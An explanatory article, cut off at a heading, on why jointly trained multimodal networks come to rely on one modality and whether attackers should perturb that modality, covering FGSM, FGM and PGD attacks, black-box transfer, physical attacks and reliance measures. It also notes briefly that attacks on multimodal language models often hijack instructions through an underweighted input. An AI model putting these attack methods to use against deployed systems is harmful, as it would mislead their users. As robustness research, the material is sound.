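# Dominant modalities in multimodal networks and which input an attacker should perturb

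## Multimodal networks, adversarial perturbations and the claim to be tested

A multimodal network is a neural network that produces one output from several kinds of input, called modalities. It might combine camera images with LiDAR point clouds (laser measurements of distance), or video frames with a soundtrack. Engineers combine modalities because one can carry information that another lacks, and because a second should help when the first fails. In practice, a network that learns from several modalities at once often depends mostly on one, called the dominant modality.

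Neural networks also make mistakes on inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Together, these two facts suggest that an attacker should find the dominant modality and perturb it, and that a defender should train the network so that no modality dominates. Both ideas rest on several separate assumptions.

### A classifier for sound and video

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, studied a simple network that names the event in a short clip from its audio waveform xₐ and one video frame xᵥ. One of their datasets consists of solos on eleven instruments, so an input might be a clip of someone playing the trumpet. Each input type has its own encoder, a network that turns raw input into a list of numbers called features. The waveform encoder is a one-dimensional convolutional network, and the frame encoder is a ResNet,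 a standard image network. The fusion step joins the two feature lists end to end, and a final layer turns the joined list into eleven scores, one per instrument.

If that final layer is linear, the scores come apart again. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *BalanceBenchmark*, a survey of uneven learning across modalities, write the weights of such a layer as one block per modality. The score for class k is then

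s(k) = sₐ(k) + sᵥ(k) + b(k),

where sₐ(k) comes from the sound alone, sᵥ(k) from the frame alone, and b(k) is a constant. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, p(k) = exp s(k) / Σⱼ exp s(j). For a trumpet clip the cross-entropy loss is L = −log p(trumpet), which is near zero when the network is confidently right and grows without limit as the probability of "trumpet" falls. Joint training adjusts both encoders and the final layer together to reduce this one loss. Only the sum of the two scores enters the loss, so a network can do well on trumpet clips with a large sₐ and an sᵥ close to nothing.

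Intermediate fusion joins features in the middle of the network, and *MILES* (2025) describes it as the most common setting. Early fusion combines the inputs before any encoder has processed them, so they must share a format, a difficulty that *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (2024) stresses. A camera image and a depth map of the same scene can share a pixel grid, but a waveform and a video frame cannot. Late fusion combines predictions, for example by averaging the class scores of a sound classifier and an image classifier.

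These names do not distinguish separate from joint training, which matters here because modalities that never share a loss cannot suppress each other's learning. Most of the late-fusion systems in that medical review combine separately trained models. The trumpet network has the additive output of a late-fusion system but trains on a shared loss, so arguments about joint training apply to it. In networks with cross-attention, features of one modality affect how another is processed, so the output no longer separates cleanly into sₐ and sᵥ.

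### Perturbations and the attack budget

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations that make a model answer wrongly with high confidence. Its explanation of why small changes suffice requires only a linear score. If n input values have weights of average magnitude m, and each value shifts by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a shift of 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the score rises by about 5.9. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

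The attack budget is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured by a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the budget as a set of allowed perturbations around each input. For images, they choose the set so that the perturbed images look much the same to a person.

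Two modalities have two budgets, which Tian and Xu write as εₐ for sound and εᵥ for the frame. In a single-modality attack, one budget is zero, so an attacker who alters the sound leaves the frame clean. Comparing an attack on sound with an attack on the frame requires a way to convert between the two budgets, and the mathematics doesn't provide one. Budgets that are equal in the ℓ∞ norm are unequal in the ℓ₂ norm, and vice versa. For example, changing every value by 1/255 gives an ℓ₂ length of about 1.5 for the frame above, but only about 0.5 for a second of audio at 16,000 samples.

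Researchers set perturbation budgets for different modalities in different ways. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) allowed 8/256 for video frames, 0.8 for audio spectrograms and one replaced word per sentence for text. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) perturbed the encoders' features instead of the raw inputs and set each budget as a fixed fraction of the features' magnitude. Any finding that one modality is "easier to attack" depends on choices like these.

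### Gradient attacks

Training computes how the loss changes with the network's weights and moves the weights to lower it. A gradient attack leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss changes with the input, and moves the input to raise it. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to the waveform of the trumpet clip. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

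xₐ + ε · sign(g).

Every sample of the waveform moves by exactly ε, up or down, which uses the whole of an ℓ∞ budget. The fast gradient method (FGM) also takes one step but fits an ℓ₂ budget:

xₐ + ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

In this version, the samples with the most influence on the loss change the most. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) uses it, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as "Fast Gradient L₂". The two abbreviations differ by only one letter, but the methods have different perturbation budgets.

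One step follows the slope at the starting point, and the slope may change along the way. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) accordingly notes that FGSM underestimates how badly a network can fail. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step many times. On the trumpet clip it runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean waveform, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the altered waveform and the clean frame through the network and compute the loss.
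3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the waveform and take a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the waveform has left the allowed set, move it back to the nearest point inside, then return to step 2.

The frame stays fixed but is included in every pass, so the attack searches for the sound that does the most harm when paired with that frame. Step 3 uses the FGM direction for ℓ₂ budgets and the sign of the gradient for ℓ∞ budgets. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack.

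All of these methods need the network's gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

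The two main black-box methods are estimating a useful perturbation direction from the target's answers to many queries, and transfer, which is running PGD on a substitute network and hoping the result also fools the target. The substitute for a multimodal target can be as simple as a network with a single modality. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested perturbations made on such a network, an approach that requires no knowledge of how the target fuses its inputs.

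### Reliance, sensitivity and attack access

The claim about dominant modalities draws on three quantities that are easy to mistake for one another.

Reliance is the accuracy a trained network loses when a modality disappears or becomes uninformative. In an audio-visual network, it can be measured by muting every clip in the test set and counting the additional errors, then restoring the sound, blacking out the frames and counting again. The dominant modality is the one whose removal adds more errors.

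A modality's sensitivity, or Lipschitz constant, is the most its score can change per unit of perturbation. An encoder has low sensitivity if small changes to its input barely change its output, however useful that output may be.

The modality a network relies on most can differ from the one most vulnerable to attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the sound in a trumpet clip puts "trumpet" 4 points ahead of "saxophone" and the frame adds 1, making the lead 5. On other clips the frame's small contribution sometimes favours the wrong instrument, so muting the sound greatly reduces accuracy, while blacking out the frames reduces it only slightly. Sound is therefore the dominant modality. Now suppose the worst perturbation within budget lowers the lead by 2 points when applied to the waveform, leaving "trumpet" 3 points ahead, but by 6 when applied to the frame, putting "saxophone"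 ahead by 1. Perturbing a modality can do more damage than removing it because a perturbation can replace the modality's evidence with false evidence. The amount of false evidence depends on how steeply the encoder responds to changes in its input.

The result could as easily have been the opposite, because a network that depends on sound may also give the sound score a larger fusion weight in the decision, which would amplify any disturbance of the sound. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) combines fusion weight c and sensitivity τ in a single indicator, η = cτ.

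Attack access is how much equipment and knowledge an attacker needs to alter a given sensor's input in the world. It cannot be determined from the network's accuracy or gradients. If the attacker uploads the trumpet clip as a file, they can alter either modality equally easily. If a microphone and camera record the clip live in a concert hall, the attacker can alter the sound with a loudspeaker, but altering the frame requires placing something in view that still works from the camera's distance and angle and in the hall's lighting. NIST categorises such physically realisable attacks separately, and its examples include printed eyeglass frames used against face recognition and stickers on road signs.

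An attacker may also have no access to the layer being perturbed. Miyato and colleagues perturbed the numerical vectors that represent words, but noted that the perturbed vectors match no actual words and that an adversary presumably cannot reach that layer. They proposed their method as a way to stabilise training and did not claim it was a defence. Any comparison of modalities based on features, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, likewise ranks weaknesses inside the network without showing that an outsider can exploit them.

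### Four premises

Written out, the argument from dominance to a target has four premises.

**The first premise is that joint training makes a network rely mainly on one modality.** *MOSAIC* (2026) summarises the usual explanation as competition between modalities and greedy learning, in which training fits the easiest modality first and leaves the others under-trained. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) goes further and treats the imbalance as a structural consequence of training under a shared objective. On that view, any jointly trained network should have a dominant modality, and an attacker could rely on this.

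**The second premise is that an outsider can tell which modality is dominant.** Measuring reliance directly means running the target network with a modality missing, which an outsider may be unable to do. *AIM* (2025) identifies the dominant modality as the one with the higher accuracy on its own, which may offer an easier test, since anyone with similar clips could train a sound classifier and an image classifier and compare their accuracy. The premise requires this comparison to identify the dominant modality in a network the attacker has never seen. It matters most to black-box attackers, because an attacker with white-box knowledge can run PGD on each modality and keep whichever attack works better.

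**Premise 3: perturbing the dominant modality does the most damage for a given budget.** This premise assumes that a network is most sensitive to the modality it relies on most, and the literature supports that to differing degrees. *Modality Equilibrium Matters* (2025) lists greater vulnerability to adversarial attack among the effects of over-relying on a dominant modality. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* makes the weaker claim that such a network can be sensitive to noise or missing information in that modality, both of which are much milder tests than a worst-case perturbation. Yang, Wei and colleagues say that attacks on the preferred modality become far more effective when that modality is itself vulnerable.

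*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists imbalanced reliance and uneven vulnerability as two separate weaknesses. It also connects imbalanced reliance with attacks that exploit the *underweighted* modality, whose content the model may fail to check properly against its main source of evidence. This suggests perturbing the underweighted input rather than the dominant one. The survey covers language models that accept images and audio, where a successful attack often hijacks the model's instructions, so it does not settle the question for a classifier of trumpet clips. It does show that attacking the dominant modality is only one of several strategies that could be inferred from imbalance.

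**Premise 4: balancing the modalities during training would remove the target or move it.** Balancing methods change training to make a network learn from all its modalities. Some scale down the dominant modality's gradients to slow its learning, and others withhold modalities at random so that the network cannot rely on any one. If dominance creates the weak point, a network that relies equally on sound and picture should have no single best target, and one in which balancing makes the other modality dominant should have a new one. But these methods aim to change how much each encoder learns, and they don't require any encoder to respond less steeply to small changes in its input. The network could therefore come to rely equally on both modalities while the same one remains the more sensitive.

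## Why joint training favours one modality

The idea that joint training makes a network rely mainly on one modality goes back to a result in video recognition. In 2020, Wang, Tran and Feiszli observed that a jointly trained network could be less accurate than the best network trained on just one of its modalities. This was unexpected, because the joint network could in principle have ignored the extra input. They found that modalities overfit and generalise at different rates, and proposed Gradient Blending, which reweights the modalities' losses to correct for this. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, saw the same shortfall in accuracy when they classified items from a picture and a text.

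Later networks do not always show this effect. *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion* (2021) reports that adding sound to a video classifier raised accuracy by about 1% on Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips of human actions. In *Learnable Irrelevant Modality Dropout for Multimodal Action Recognition on Modality-Specific Annotated Videos* (2022), accuracy on Kinetics was 26.8% with sound alone, 79.1% with images alone and 81.6% with both, although that system also learned to discard irrelevant modalities.

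A joint network can also beat networks trained on either modality alone and still have poorly trained encoders. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, found this on VGGSound, a set of video clips in 309 sound-related classes. They froze the joint network's encoders and trained a new classifier on each one's features. Both encoders did worse than the same encoders trained alone, and the drop was larger for the visual encoder.

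### The shared error term

Peng and colleagues trace the problem to one factor in the gradients. In the trumpet network's scores, s = W₁φ₁ + W₂φ₂ + b, let φ₁ and φ₂ be the sound and frame features, and W₁ and W₂ the matching blocks of the final layer. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class k is

e(k) = p(k) − 1 for the right class, and e(k) = p(k) for every other class.

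Let e be the list of these errors, and let J₁ and J₂ describe how each encoder's features change with its weights. The chain rule then gives

- sound: e φ₁ᵀ for the block W₁, and J₁ᵀ W₁ᵀ e for the encoder;
- frame: e φ₂ᵀ for the block W₂, and J₂ᵀ W₂ᵀ e for the encoder.

In the second line, every term except the error e comes from the frame's side of the network. The sound can therefore affect the frame encoder's training only through e, and a clip with an error near zero barely changes either encoder.

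Suppose there are only two classes, trumpet and saxophone. At the start the network scores them equally, so the probability of "trumpet" is 0.5 and the error has size 0.5. If the sound then puts "trumpet" 3 points ahead while the frame still contributes nothing, the probability rises to 0.953 and the error falls to 0.047. If nothing on the frame's side has changed, its gradient is about a tenth of its starting value. At a lead of 5 points, it is about 1.3% of that value.

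The same small error multiplies the sound's gradient, so the shared term slows both encoders equally. The slowdown hurts the frame encoder more because the sound encoder has already learned something by then. Suppose each modality's lead grows in proportion to the error, nine times as fast for sound as for the frame. The leads then keep a ratio of nine to one throughout training. Longer training helps little, because raising the total lead from 3 to 6 takes about seventeen times as long as reaching 3.

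The frame encoder's gradient shrinks only on clips that the sound encoder already gets right. A clip with muffled or misleading sound still produces a large error, which gives the frame encoder a strong gradient. If the sound encoder has enough capacity to memorise these clips too, the frame encoder loses that gradient as well.

The argument extends beyond two modalities and cross-entropy. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, extend it to any number of modalities and to classifiers with several nonlinear layers. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026), which studies graphs whose nodes carry text and images, derives the same result for squared error, with the gap between prediction and target in place of e. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, state it for a general fusion classifier,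 where every encoder's gradient contains the derivative of the loss with respect to the classifier's output. Here the next factor in the gradient, how the output responds to one modality's features, may also depend on the other modalities, so the clean separation above no longer holds.

Joint training does not always produce a dominant modality. In *See-Saw Modality Balance*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) froze an image encoder and a text encoder and trained only the layers above them on three datasets. Images dominated on Food-101 and text on Hateful Memes, and in both cases the dominant modality's loss fell faster. On MM-IMDb, removing either modality reduced performance by about the same amount, and the gap between the two losses narrowed during training. The MM-IMDb result is hard to reconcile with *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, which treats dominance as a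 structural consequence of any shared objective.

### Competition from the first steps

The shared error explains how one modality keeps its lead, but we had to assume a ratio of nine to one. Huang and colleagues show how a tiny initial difference can grow until the network uses almost none of the information from the other modality.

The proof uses artificial data with K classes and two modalities. In each modality, every class has its own feature, a fixed direction in the input space, and an input is a sparse mixture of these features plus noise. The correct class's feature is usually strong. With a small probability μ, which can differ between the modalities, it is weaker than the features of wrong classes, and that modality alone is then not enough to classify the input correctly. Each encoder is a single layer of neurons with a smoothed ReLU, a function that is zero for negative inputs,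 curves upward just above zero and then becomes a straight line. The network adds the two encoders' outputs and keeps its final-layer weights fixed. Gradient descent trains the encoders, starting from small random weights.

A network trained on one modality reaches zero training error, and its test error is close to μ, the share of insufficient inputs. The joint network also reaches zero training error, but with high probability at least one of its encoders has failed to learn its modality's features properly. Tested alone, that encoder is wrong on at least 1/K of inputs. Huang and colleagues describe this as almost random guessing, which overstates the bound. With 100 classes, the bound guarantees only that the error is at least 1%, whereas a random guess is wrong 99% of the time. The bound still matters because μ is much smaller than 1/K in their setting.

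The joint network's overall test error is the average of the single-modality errors, weighted by each modality's chance of winning. Suppose sound alone has an error of 1%, frames alone have 4%, and sound wins four times in five. The joint network's error is then about 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%, which is worse than sound alone.

Joint training favours one modality because of how neurons grow when they start near zero. Let Γ measure how well an encoder's best neuron matches the feature of a given class. Early in training, each step increases Γ by an amount proportional to Γ^(q−1), where q is at least 3. With q = 3, growth is proportional to Γ², so a small lead widens quickly. If two equally strong modalities start with Γ at 0.010 and 0.011, the first has reached only about 0.1 when the second reaches 1. If both start ten times lower, the first has reached only about 0.011 at that point. By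 then the loss is falling, and the trailing modality stays near its starting level until training has almost converged.

The modality with the stronger signal is more likely to win, but the weaker one can still win even when the difference in strength is extreme. The modalities also compete separately for each class, so sound could win for trumpets and the frame for cellos. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts could therefore prefer different modalities, and an attacker's trained copy of the target might not share its preference. This result applies to one-layer encoders and very many classes, and does not establish how often such reversals happen in a deep network.

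Huang and colleagues' experiment with images and text fits the class-by-class account. An image-only network had some success on certain classes, including "fabric" and "business", but the image encoder from the joint network scored zero on them.

*Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) trained audio and visual encoders separately, each for five different lengths of time, and paired them to create 25 starting points for joint training. The encoders' initial strengths varied widely, and in some pairs audio was positioned to suppress vision before joint training began. Longer separate training was not always better, because as the visual encoder's training increased from 50 to 200 epochs (passes through the data), an estimate of the information available only from both modalities together rose from 0.27 to 0.30 and then fell to 0.28.

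### How long the single-modality phase lasts

Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2023), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, calculate how long a network keeps using only one modality. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network can represent only what a single matrix could. However, having several layers makes it learn in stages, and the equations that describe this learning are simple enough to solve. The theory assumes squared error, small initial weights and very small training steps.

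The simplest case has one number per modality, x_A and x_B, and a target y. With late fusion, the network multiplies each input by its own two weights and adds the results. All weights start at a small value u. Let r_A be the average of the product y·x_A and r_B the average of y·x_B, and suppose r_A > r_B > 0.

1. At first the output is close to zero, so the error is close to y itself. Each weight grows exponentially, at rate r_A for modality A and r_B for modality B.
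2. Modality A's weights reach a normal size at time t_A ≈ ln(1/u)/r_A. Modality B's weights are still small.
3. The network now predicts everything it can from x_A. From here on B's weights grow at a new rate r′, the average of x_B times the error that remains.
4. The network learns B at a later time t_B, and adding up the two stages of B's growth gives

t_B / t_A = 1 + (r_A − r_B) / r′.

Zhang, Latham and Saxe derive the matrix form of this ratio. The shared error appears in r′, which shrinks if A has already explained most of what B could predict. Take inputs with variance 1, r_A = 3 and r_B = 1.8. If x_A and x_B are uncorrelated, r′ is also 1.8 and the network learns B at 1.67 times t_A. If their correlation is 0.5, r′ drops to 0.3 and the ratio rises to 5. A larger gap between r_A and r_B also lengthens the phase. So if two modalities largely repeat each other, which otherwise makes them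 attractive as backups, the network can spend a long time using only one.

This result depends heavily on where the modalities are fused. With early fusion, both inputs feed the same first layer and share every later weight, so the two modalities' weights grow together and there is no single-modality phase. With late fusion, each modality must build up its own full stack of layers. Extra depth makes both learning times much longer, but in the one-number case their ratio stays the same. Intermediate fusion falls between the two, because learning A also enlarges the weights in the shared layers above the fusion point, and B can use these immediately. If the initial weights are 0.1 and each modality has at least three layers of its own, each shared layer reduces B's additional wait, relative to t_A, roughly tenfold. Zhang, Latham and Saxe's general result is that the deeper the layer at which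 fusion occurs, the longer the single-modality phase.

In these equations, the phase ends by itself with enough data and training time. It can become permanent if the network has more parameters than the data can determine. During a long phase, the network can then fit the training set, including its noise, with modality A alone, which leaves no error to train B. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* makes the stronger claim that the temporary phase produces a persistent bias which scaling gradients cannot fully correct, but the linear theory supports persistence only under overfitting.

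Zhang, Latham and Saxe find similar behaviour in some nonlinear networks, including ones trained on noisy images of handwritten digits. But early fusion is not a general solution, because it fails on one of their tasks involving exclusive-or, where the answer depends on whether two inputs differ.

The sharp phases may be partly a product of small models. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) studies linear networks without separate modalities and finds that the loss falls in a staircase, with long waits of order ln(1/u) between sudden drops. As the dimension grows, the staircase becomes a continuous curve. If the same holds for multimodal networks, a large network would shift its reliance gradually, with no distinct moment when it starts to use the second modality.

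The two theories do not cover every cause of imbalance. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes the loss of a modality to neurons in the fusion layers that respond to unrelated features from several modalities at once, together with a general tendency of networks to find simple, low-rank solutions. In this account, the modalities share neurons as well as the error, and they interfere with each other inside the fusion layers.

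In transformers, the order of training can determine which modality dominates. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) trained small transformers to infer a labelling rule from examples in their input. When the model learned the first modality alone and received the second later, the first became primary. When both were present from the beginning, the second became primary, because the labels in that setup came immediately after its tokens. Since the preference depended on the training schedule and the layout of the input, an attacker who knew only that a system takes text and images could not tell which one it favours.

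### Informative modalities and quickly learned ones

Peng and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the modality that performs better, and Wei, Hu and colleagues to the one with more discriminative information. The derivation requires only that one modality reduces the error first. An informative modality often does, but in the linear theory a less informative one can do so instead.

In the one-number example, the network first learns the modality with the larger average product with the target, r. If the inputs are uncorrelated, a modality can reduce the squared error by r² divided by the variance of its input. Let A have variance 16 and r_A = 1.6, and let B have variance 1 and r_B = 1. The network learns A first, although A reduces the error by only 0.16 and B reduces it by 1. Zhang, Latham and Saxe call this a superficial modality preference. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via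 Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) shows it in a toy task where the loss falls less when the network learns its first modality than when it learns its second. Recording A in different units could change the order without changing the information in A, but engineers usually rescale inputs, which weakens this effect.

An attacker can estimate which modality is more informative by training a separate classifier on each and comparing their accuracy. But if the target network stopped training while it still favoured a quickly learned but less informative modality, an attacker using this shortcut would choose the wrong one.

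Relying on a single modality may also be right for the data. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, argue this from experiments on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 short clips of actors speaking with different emotions. In an ordinary joint network, the audio branch does better than the visual one. If imbalance were the problem, speeding up the audio branch's learning should have lowered accuracy, but multiplying its gradient by five raised it.

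Their explanation treats the network as a weighted average of two predictors, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, with weights that add up to 1. If the predictors' fluctuations are uncorrelated and have variances V₁ and V₂, the average has variance w₁²V₁ + w₂²V₂. This is smallest when w₁/w₂ = V₂/V₁, so equal weights are best only if the variances are equal. For V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a variance of 0.8. Equal weights give 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the first predictor alone.

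Predictions from the sound and picture of the same clip will usually have correlated errors, which strengthens the objection. If the two predictors' errors in this example have a covariance of 1, any positive weight on the second predictor raises the variance, so it is best to rely entirely on the first.

But this calculation treats the two predictors as fixed. A visual encoder that makes noisy predictions should get a low weight, but its predictions may be noisy only because joint training left it undertrained. Peng and colleagues' procedure helps to check this by comparing an encoder taken from the joint network with one trained alone. If the jointly trained encoder is as good, the network's low reliance on it probably reflects how little useful information that modality carries. If it is much worse, joint training has suppressed it.

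On VGGSound, both encoders fell short, including the dominant audio one. This is consistent with the shared error slowing both encoders' training, and makes the CREMA-D result less paradoxical, since the stronger encoder may also have needed more training. *PDMP* (2026) likewise identifies insufficient learning of the better-performing modality as the main bottleneck. Its best CREMA-D result came at a weighting of 0.71, where 1 would be balanced, and it argues that balancing lowers performance on AVE, a dataset of audio-visual events.

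How much of an imbalance is justified depends on the data. Xu and colleagues adjusted the settings of several balancing methods and compared accuracy with a measure of imbalance. Reducing a large imbalance improved accuracy steadily, but once the imbalance was fairly low, reducing it further brought no gain. They attributed this to the modalities carrying different amounts of information. Sound adds about 1% on the full Kinetics test set, but *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion* reports a gain of over 4% on a subset of classes chosen for their distinctive sounds. In Vo and colleagues' comparisons, ordinary joint training reached about 61.6% on CREMA-D, nearly ten points below the same kind of network with adjusted gradients, so joint training had not used all the useful information. Their comparisons also include the sentiment datasets CMU-MOSI and CH-SIMS, where text alone is nearly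 as good as all the modalities together and earlier balancing methods had reported only modest gains.

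## Measuring reliance and predicting the dominant modality

The second premise is that an outsider can tell which modality a network relies on. Checking this requires a measure of reliance, and the common measures can give conflicting results for the same network.

### Deleting and shuffling

Muting the sound or blacking out the frames removes a modality by setting its input to zero. But if training included no black frames, some of the lost accuracy comes from the network's odd response to them rather than from the missing picture. In *SHAPE*, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) use zeros when one modality is absent. When all of them are absent, they instead use the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, because a network given only zeros produces one fixed answer that depends on arbitrary factors such as its initial weights.

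Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, shuffle the modality instead. Applied to the trumpet network, their method keeps each clip's sound and takes the frame from another test clip drawn at random. The perceptual score of the frame is

P = (accuracy with the right frames − accuracy with shuffled frames) / Z.

Z can be the network's own accuracy, which suits comparisons between networks on one task. It can also be the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of guessing the most common class, which suits comparisons between tasks. LXMERT, one of the tested networks, answers questions about images. Shuffling the images lowered its accuracy from 69.0% to 36.5%, and shuffling the questions lowered it to 27.4%, so the question was the dominant modality, although the network used both.

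Deletion and shuffling can give opposite answers. In the earlier clip, the sound puts "trumpet" 4 points ahead of "saxophone" and the frame adds 1. Muting the sound leaves "trumpet" ahead by 1, so the prediction doesn't change. Replacing the sound with that of an equally clear saxophone clip puts "saxophone" ahead by 3. Deletion tests whether the network can still classify the clip correctly without the sound, while shuffling tests whether the wrong sound can mislead it. Shuffling is closer to what an attacker does, though an attacker with a small budget can't replace the whole recording.

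Shuffling also has problems. If the random draw is another trumpet clip, the new sound supports the right answer. Hu and colleagues point out that swaps within a class and swaps between classes push the score in opposite directions, and propose reporting the two separately. Shuffling also produces combinations that never occur, such as a cello that sounds like a trumpet. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows with simple examples that flexible models respond unpredictably to such inputs, which can make importance scores misleading. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) raises the same objection, giving the example of shuffled records that list children as retired.

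A score near zero is also ambiguous. In a task where networks hold a dialogue about an image, Gat and colleagues found that shuffling the image's caption did not reduce one network's performance. That network may not have used captions, or its other inputs may have outweighed them.

### The conditional utilization rate

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) measure reliance inside the network. Their networks have two branches, one per modality, with fusion modules connecting matching layers. A fusion module condenses each branch's features into a short list of averages, passes both lists through a few shared layers, and returns a scaling factor for every feature map in each branch. The network's output is the average of the two branches' predictions, and the training loss is the sum of their cross-entropy losses.

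Each branch here has its own error, whereas both encoders in the trumpet network share one. A branch can still reduce its error without learning much from its own modality, because the fusion modules supply information from the other modality.

One of their networks recognises hand gestures from ordinary colour video (RGB) and depth video. To find out how much the RGB branch depends on depth, Wu and colleagues replace the depth features entering its fusion modules with their average over the training set. If A is the RGB branch's normal test accuracy and A′ its accuracy after this replacement, the conditional utilization rate of depth given RGB is

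u(depth|RGB) = (A − A′) / A.

Swapping the two modalities gives u(RGB|depth). In this network, u(depth|RGB) was 0.63 and u(RGB|depth) was 0.01. If both branches were normally right 80% of the time, losing depth would reduce the RGB branch's accuracy to about 30%, while losing RGB would reduce the depth branch's accuracy only to about 79%. Wu and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the imbalance, which here is 0.62 on a scale from −1 to 1.

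Replacing features with averages probably disturbs the network less than zeros or mismatched clips would, since the scaling factors stay near their usual values. But the rates describe the two branches, not the averaged prediction that an attacker wants to change. They can also miss redundancy, because both rates are close to zero if each branch can do the task with its own modality, however much the branches normally use each other. An imbalance of zero could come from such a network or from one in which each branch depends heavily on the other. Computing the rates requires access to the network's internal features and training data, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

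### What repeated training reveals

The same work introduced the greedy-learning explanation mentioned earlier. Under this "greedy learner hypothesis", a network comes to rely on whichever modality it can learn from fastest. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) still uses the hypothesis to explain why one modality dominates.

To test the hypothesis, Wu and colleagues trained many networks on each of three datasets, varying the random starting weights and the learning rate. Colored-and-gray-MNIST shows each handwritten digit once in a single colour and once in grey. ModelNet40 shows three-dimensional objects from the front and rear. NVGesture contains hand gestures.

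| Dataset | Modalities | Accuracy of each alone | Networks trained | Size of the mean imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-and-gray-MNIST | coloured digit, grey digit | 41%, 99% | 80 | about 0.3 |
| ModelNet40 | front view, rear view | 89%, 88% | 27 | about 0.1 |
| NVGesture | RGB, depth | 78% for the better one | 60 | about 0.4 |

They also trained networks on two identical inputs, such as two copies of the same grey digit. In many of these networks, one copy strongly dominated. Across all runs the imbalances spread evenly around zero, so which copy dominated was random. This fits the proof by Huang and colleagues that a small initial lead can determine which modality dominates. It also complicates the greedy learner hypothesis, because neither copy is easier to learn from. Differences in learning speed must therefore come partly from the starting weights.

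Wu and colleagues tracked learning speed by comparing how much each training step changed a branch's own weights with how much it changed the fusion weights that bring in the other modality. The distributions of these speeds closely followed those of the imbalance. This supports their account, but the speeds are measured inside the joint network, so they partly reflect which modality that network was already learning to use. An outsider could not obtain them in advance.

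The mean imbalances of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 show that networks rely more on one modality on average, but an attacker targets a single network, which may differ from the average. Suppose that every network has an imbalance of size 0.6, close to that of the gesture network, and that only its direction varies. If the modality that is usually dominant dominates in a share p of networks, the mean is 0.6 × (2p − 1). That share is then 75% on Colored-and-gray-MNIST, 58% on ModelNet40 and 83% on NVGesture. On these assumptions, always choosing the usually dominant modality would work fairly well for gestures but hardly better than chance for ModelNet40. If individual imbalances were smaller, their direction would be more predictable, but dominance would also matter less. Since the runs cover a wide range of learning rates, an attacker who knew the target's learning rate might do better.

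Other training choices that an outsider rarely knows also affect the imbalance. L1 regularization adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, which pushes many weights towards zero. On ModelNet40, Wu and colleagues tried ten values of λ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³ and trained three networks with each. The imbalance grew with the share of weights that were almost zero, and rose markedly once λ reached 10⁻⁵. This may be because the penalty discourages the network from learning a second set of features when the first already fits the data. Knowing that a network was strongly regularized would suggest that it has a dominant modality, but not which one.

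### When the weaker modality wins

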